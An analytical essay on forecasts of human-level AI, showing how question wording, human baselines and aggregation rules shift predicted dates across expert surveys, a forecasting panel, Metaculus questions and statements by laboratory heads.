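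The bias doesn't explain every gap. Guo and colleagues kept 522 of the 3,466 questions their annotators wrote, and dropped the others mainly because they tested eyesight alone or had debatable answers. The selection they describe didn't depend on whether models failed. People still beat the best model by almost 40 points, so models really are much worse than people at working out what a scene implies.

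Tests built from tasks that AI has failed exaggerate its gaps and make forecasts too late, while incomplete lists of domains make forecasts too early. Exaggerated gaps are the greater risk in forecasting when AI will surpass people at most things, because a few missing domains hardly change the middle of a long list. But in forecasting when AI will surpass people at everything, leaving out a single domain can make the date years too early.

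## How the forecast date moves with the definition

Most published dates for human-level AI come from people answering a question, not from a list of the gaps between AI and human abilities. Whoever writes the question chooses the domains, the human baseline and the rule for combining results across domains. If respondents took the wording literally, stricter definitions would get later dates, but the answers to some of the best-known questions don't follow that pattern. A forecaster therefore needs to check how respondents understood a question before using their answers.

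### Every task, or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the most cited survey. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before took part, about 15% of those invited. The survey's forecasts are now out of date, but no other survey shows as clearly how the wording of a question can change the forecast date.

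Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

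An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, there is no occupation left that they can't do, so the second date should be no later than the first. The researchers put it 69 years later, and two similar surveys had found the same thing:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
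| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The format of the questions can't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues used the same two formats for both questions. They gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for a year to go with each. They gave the other half three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The format did affect the forecasts very much. People who supplied years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away.

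Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also found the gap between tasks and occupations in the raw answers. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median respondent said 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the median respondent said 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

Averaging makes 2116 hard to interpret, though. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for occupations in 2080 and 2100 split into two groups, one near zero and the other near one. If half of a group is almost sure that something will have happened by a given year and the other half is almost sure that it won't have, the average is 50%, even though nobody in the group gives a probability near 50%. So 2116 could be the combined forecast even if hardly any respondent expected that date.

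### Why the two answers differ

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They mention several possibilities, and the survey contains some evidence on each.

The word "occupation" may bring physical work to mind in a way that "task" doesn't, an idea that the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues raises. But respondents who considered physical tasks by name did not think them a century away. They put wiring a new house 17 years off and folding laundry less than ten. When Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to go, the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), health care (56) and management (49). Manual trades were not in the top five. So physical work probably explains little of the gap. (Programming has since turned out to be among the first kinds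 of work that AI did well, which says something about how reliable these intuitions were.)

Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who expect wars or bans might therefore give later dates for occupations. But this would reduce a 30% chance to 2% only if they thought such a disruption was more than 90% likely within 20 years.

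Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about adoption and imagined hospitals and courts agreeing to replace their staff. The survey data can't show whether they did, but this could explain much of the difference between the forecast dates.

The order of the questions is another possible explanation, and probably an important one. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then tried to think of the job that would be automated last, so they had a hard case in mind. The question about "every task" doesn't prompt respondents to think of a hard case, and it is easy to read it as "tasks in general". An earlier survey fits this explanation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 2019 of when machines would do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker.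 That definition is much looser, yet the forecast was 2060, almost the same as the dates that researchers gave for "every task" in 2016 and 2022. This suggests that respondents weren't considering the hardest tenth of tasks when they gave dates for "every task".

On this reading, 2047 is a forecast for most tasks, and 2116 is closer to a forecast for the weakest domain, made by people who had just been asked to imagine it. This would mean that respondents answered different questions from the ones written in the survey.

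Two other results suggest that the overall dates depended little on forecasts for individual domains. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the forecast for when machines would outdo human workers at every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers also put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, three years later than their forecast for every task. These two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, since machines could outdo human workers without solving a problem that no human has solved. OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, three years after the forecast.

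Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that publishing two dates lets people choose the one they like. There is some evidence for this, as six of the seven articles that cited the survey and gave either date gave only the one for tasks. Pooling prevents this, but 2073 is a midpoint between two inconsistent answers and depends on weighting them equally. Readers learn more from knowing that people from the same population, randomly assigned one of the two questions, gave dates two generations apart.

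### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a round held between 20 April and 11 May.

Its definition of AGI is much more specific than the one in the researchers' survey. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Under this aggregation rule, a system that met the standard on every task in 99 occupations but on only 85% of tasks in the hundredth would fail.

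The median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. The institute also surveyed the public but does not give their median answer to this question.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% when the chance conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), in the late 2050s.

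Panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the date includes the time it takes to persuade a majority of experts. Questions of this kind can mislead the people who report the answers. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's first round asked what share of panellists would choose each of several scenarios, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities before later correcting the report. The 2026 post also leaves the definition unsettled, because a footnote describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher baseline and a vaguer rule.

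The same panel also forecast when an AI would complete software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more, with 80% success on METR's test, a milestone that can be checked quickly and leaves almost no room for interpretation. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the record was an hour and a half. Before it closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, within the range that the groups had forecast for the end of the year. If that horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the recent pace, it would pass eight hours in about October 2026, earlier than all three medians and closest to the superforecasters'.

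The institute had not asked the panel to forecast a date for AGI before, so any change in the panel's dates since 2025 is unknown. It did repeat a question about how AI's impact by 2040 would rate on a ten-point scale of technologies, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

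### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast events and can update their forecasts as often as they like. The criteria for its two long-running questions about AGI are, in effect, aggregation rules.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is settled when a single unified system passes four tests. The system must convince judges in a Turing test like the one once used for the Loebner Prize, score 90% on a set of sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret, match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, and explore all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* replaces these with a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, the assembly of a complicated model car from written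 instructions, a score of 90% on a test of knowledge in many subjects, and 90% on programming problems like those used in job interviews.

Both rules require a pass on everything, so the date is when AI passes the last test. An earlier wording of the second question, preserved in Mantic's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had a similar rule within the knowledge test. A system had to average 90% and score at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects. A system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 20% in the last would average nearly 91%, so it would fail under the old wording but pass under the new one, which sets no minimum for each subject.

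Requiring one system to pass every test rules out a collection of specialist systems, but the tests still cover only a small sample of human abilities. None involves managing people or learning a job over several months. Some conditions also have little to do with ability. The SAT test allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, which is a hard condition to meet for any model trained on much of the internet. A judge in a Turing test can also identify a model by asking for something its developer has set it to refuse.

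In late October 2026 the median forecast for "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029, according to Metaculus. The lower end could be in the past because the official date is the day the system first became public, even if its success is confirmed later. Under the rules in Metaculus (2023), developers can credibly state that their system meets the criteria, or somebody can demonstrate it. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Forecasters were therefore giving about a one-in-four chance that a system announced by 23 September, a group that would include GPT-6 Astra, already met the criteria. The rest of the uncertainty is partly about AI and partly about whether anyone will run an old video game under the right conditions.

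The median forecast date for "general" AI moved later and then earlier again. It was April 2030 in a copy of the Metaculus question from early 2025 and June 2033 that October. In 2026 it was February 2033 in June, 8 November 2030 in late October and 15 April 2030 in December. After nearly two years of progress, the date is within two weeks of where it started, although the wait is now much shorter. The criteria had only small edits, so most of this movement reflects changes in what people believed or in who was forecasting.

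Over the same period, the gap between the two questions' forecast dates shrank. The stricter question's date was over five and a half years later than the weaker one's in October 2025, four years and eight months later in June 2026, according to Metaculus at the time, and just over three years later by the following October. Forecasters seem to expect AI to pass the hard tests soon after the easy ones, even the one that needs a robot.

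However, the forecasts don't seem to be consistent across questions. In October, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, superintelligence would follow in about January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can do interview problems and build a model car. Medians don't add up exactly, and a different set of people answered each question, but it is still odd for superintelligence to come first.

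### Laboratory heads and sceptics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. The human baseline is about as high as it can be, but "most relevant fields" allows the system to be weaker in some. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that such a system would exist by early 2027.

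Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* disputes the date without disputing the definition. Its author tries to make Amodei's description precise enough to test, works out what would have to happen along the way, and concludes that the prediction will probably fail. He gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had made intermediate ones too. The deadline is now weeks away, and in November Anthropic's best public model still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

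Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, but he doesn't require Nobel-level ability. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%.

Both men sell the technology whose arrival they predict and raise money for it, and both have seen results that outsiders haven't. Independent experts are much more cautious. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of forecasts in an earlier round of the institute's panel fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings.

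Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away, but not because he thinks AI progress is about to stall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still give a late date because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of the abilities that matter. Erdil and Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, differ crucially on this point.

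### The dates side by side

The table collects these forecasts with a few from earlier sections, in rough order of date.

| Milestone | Human baseline | Rule | Forecaster | Forecast made | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Anthropic | 2025 | By early 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Best human researchers | One field, judged by what a company would choose | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027 |
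| "Weakly general" AI | Students and ordinary people | Pass all four tests | Metaculus | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| AGI score above 95% | Well-educated adult | Average of ten domains | Khoja | October 2025 | End of 2028 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Human experts | One field | Panel: superforecasters, experts, public | Spring 2026 | 2028, 2030, 2037 |
| "General" AI | Varies by test | Pass all four tests, one of them physical | Metaculus | December 2026 | April 2030 |
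| All human cognitive abilities | People in general | No gaps | Hassabis | July 2025 | 2030 |
| Growth of 30% a year | None | Economic output | Bayesian Investor | 2026 | By 2040 |
| AGI | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | Panel: superforecasters, experts | Spring 2026 | 2047, 2050 (if before 2100) |
| Every task | Human workers | Every task, more cheaply | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
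| Every occupation | Human workers | Every occupation, more cheaply | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |

Most of the dates are medians, but Anthropic's is a plain prediction. The forecasts were also made over three years, during which expectations changed a lot. The researchers who gave dates in 2023 would probably give earlier ones today.

### Words and the world

Differences in definition may not explain all of the spread in the last column. We can test this by comparing how much forecasters disagree under a single definition with how much the same forecasters' dates move when the definition changes.

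Forecasters still disagree a lot when they use the same definition. Among researchers who read the same sentence about machines doing every task and estimated the chance of it within 20 years, the 15th percentile answer was 4% and the 85th was 75%. Anthropic and the author at Redwood Research agree on what powerful AI is but disagree about when it will arrive. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all questions, about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

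The forecast date changes with the definition even when the same people make the forecasts. The panel's experts put AGI 20 years after AI that can do eight-hour software tasks, and the superforecasters put it 19 years after. Each group made both forecasts in the same weeks, so general optimism or pessimism can't explain the gaps.

Even when people define the milestone differently, we can check whether their forecasts also disagree. A consistent forecaster can't give a stricter milestone a higher probability than a looser one by the same date. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The institute's definition is looser, requiring the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks, so people who hold that view should give it at least a 35% chance by then. The median expert on the panel gave it about 20% by 2039 (a quarter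 of 80%). The difference in definitions can't reconcile these forecasts.

Some of the difference has other causes. The panel's version has to be on sale, within the cost limit and acknowledged by a majority of the panel. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they wrote six months later, after METR's report on Anthropic. None of that plausibly accounts for a gap of more than a decade, so the two groups must also expect different things to happen.

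The gap between a person's forecast dates under different definitions depends partly on how quickly they expect AI's strengths to spread to its weak domains. Lifland and colleagues think top-expert ability in everything else could follow automated AI research within months, so the choice of definition hardly matters to their forecast. It matters much more to the median expert on the panel, who expects decades between excellent software agents and AI that can do office work in general. People who disagree about whether definitions are important can therefore be disagreeing about how fast AI's abilities will spread.

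Wiblin finds much the same division behind forecasts for superintelligence, which range from 2028 to 25 years from now. Besides the spillover from checkable tasks and the limits on computing power for experiments, he says nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, or whether current training can produce abilities such as learning from very few examples and having original insights. His own view moved by about a year in the first half of 2026. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he found that imaginable and thought full automation plausible in 2028.

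He also explains why the late dates might be very late. By 2030 the AI industry is on course to use a huge share of the world's chip production, so it will no longer be able to grow by taking chips from phones and games consoles. If AI hasn't learned to improve itself by then, he expects progress to slow. Anyone who accepts this should put a good deal of probability on the next four years and spread the rest thinly over the following decades. A single median describes such a forecast badly, whichever definition it uses.
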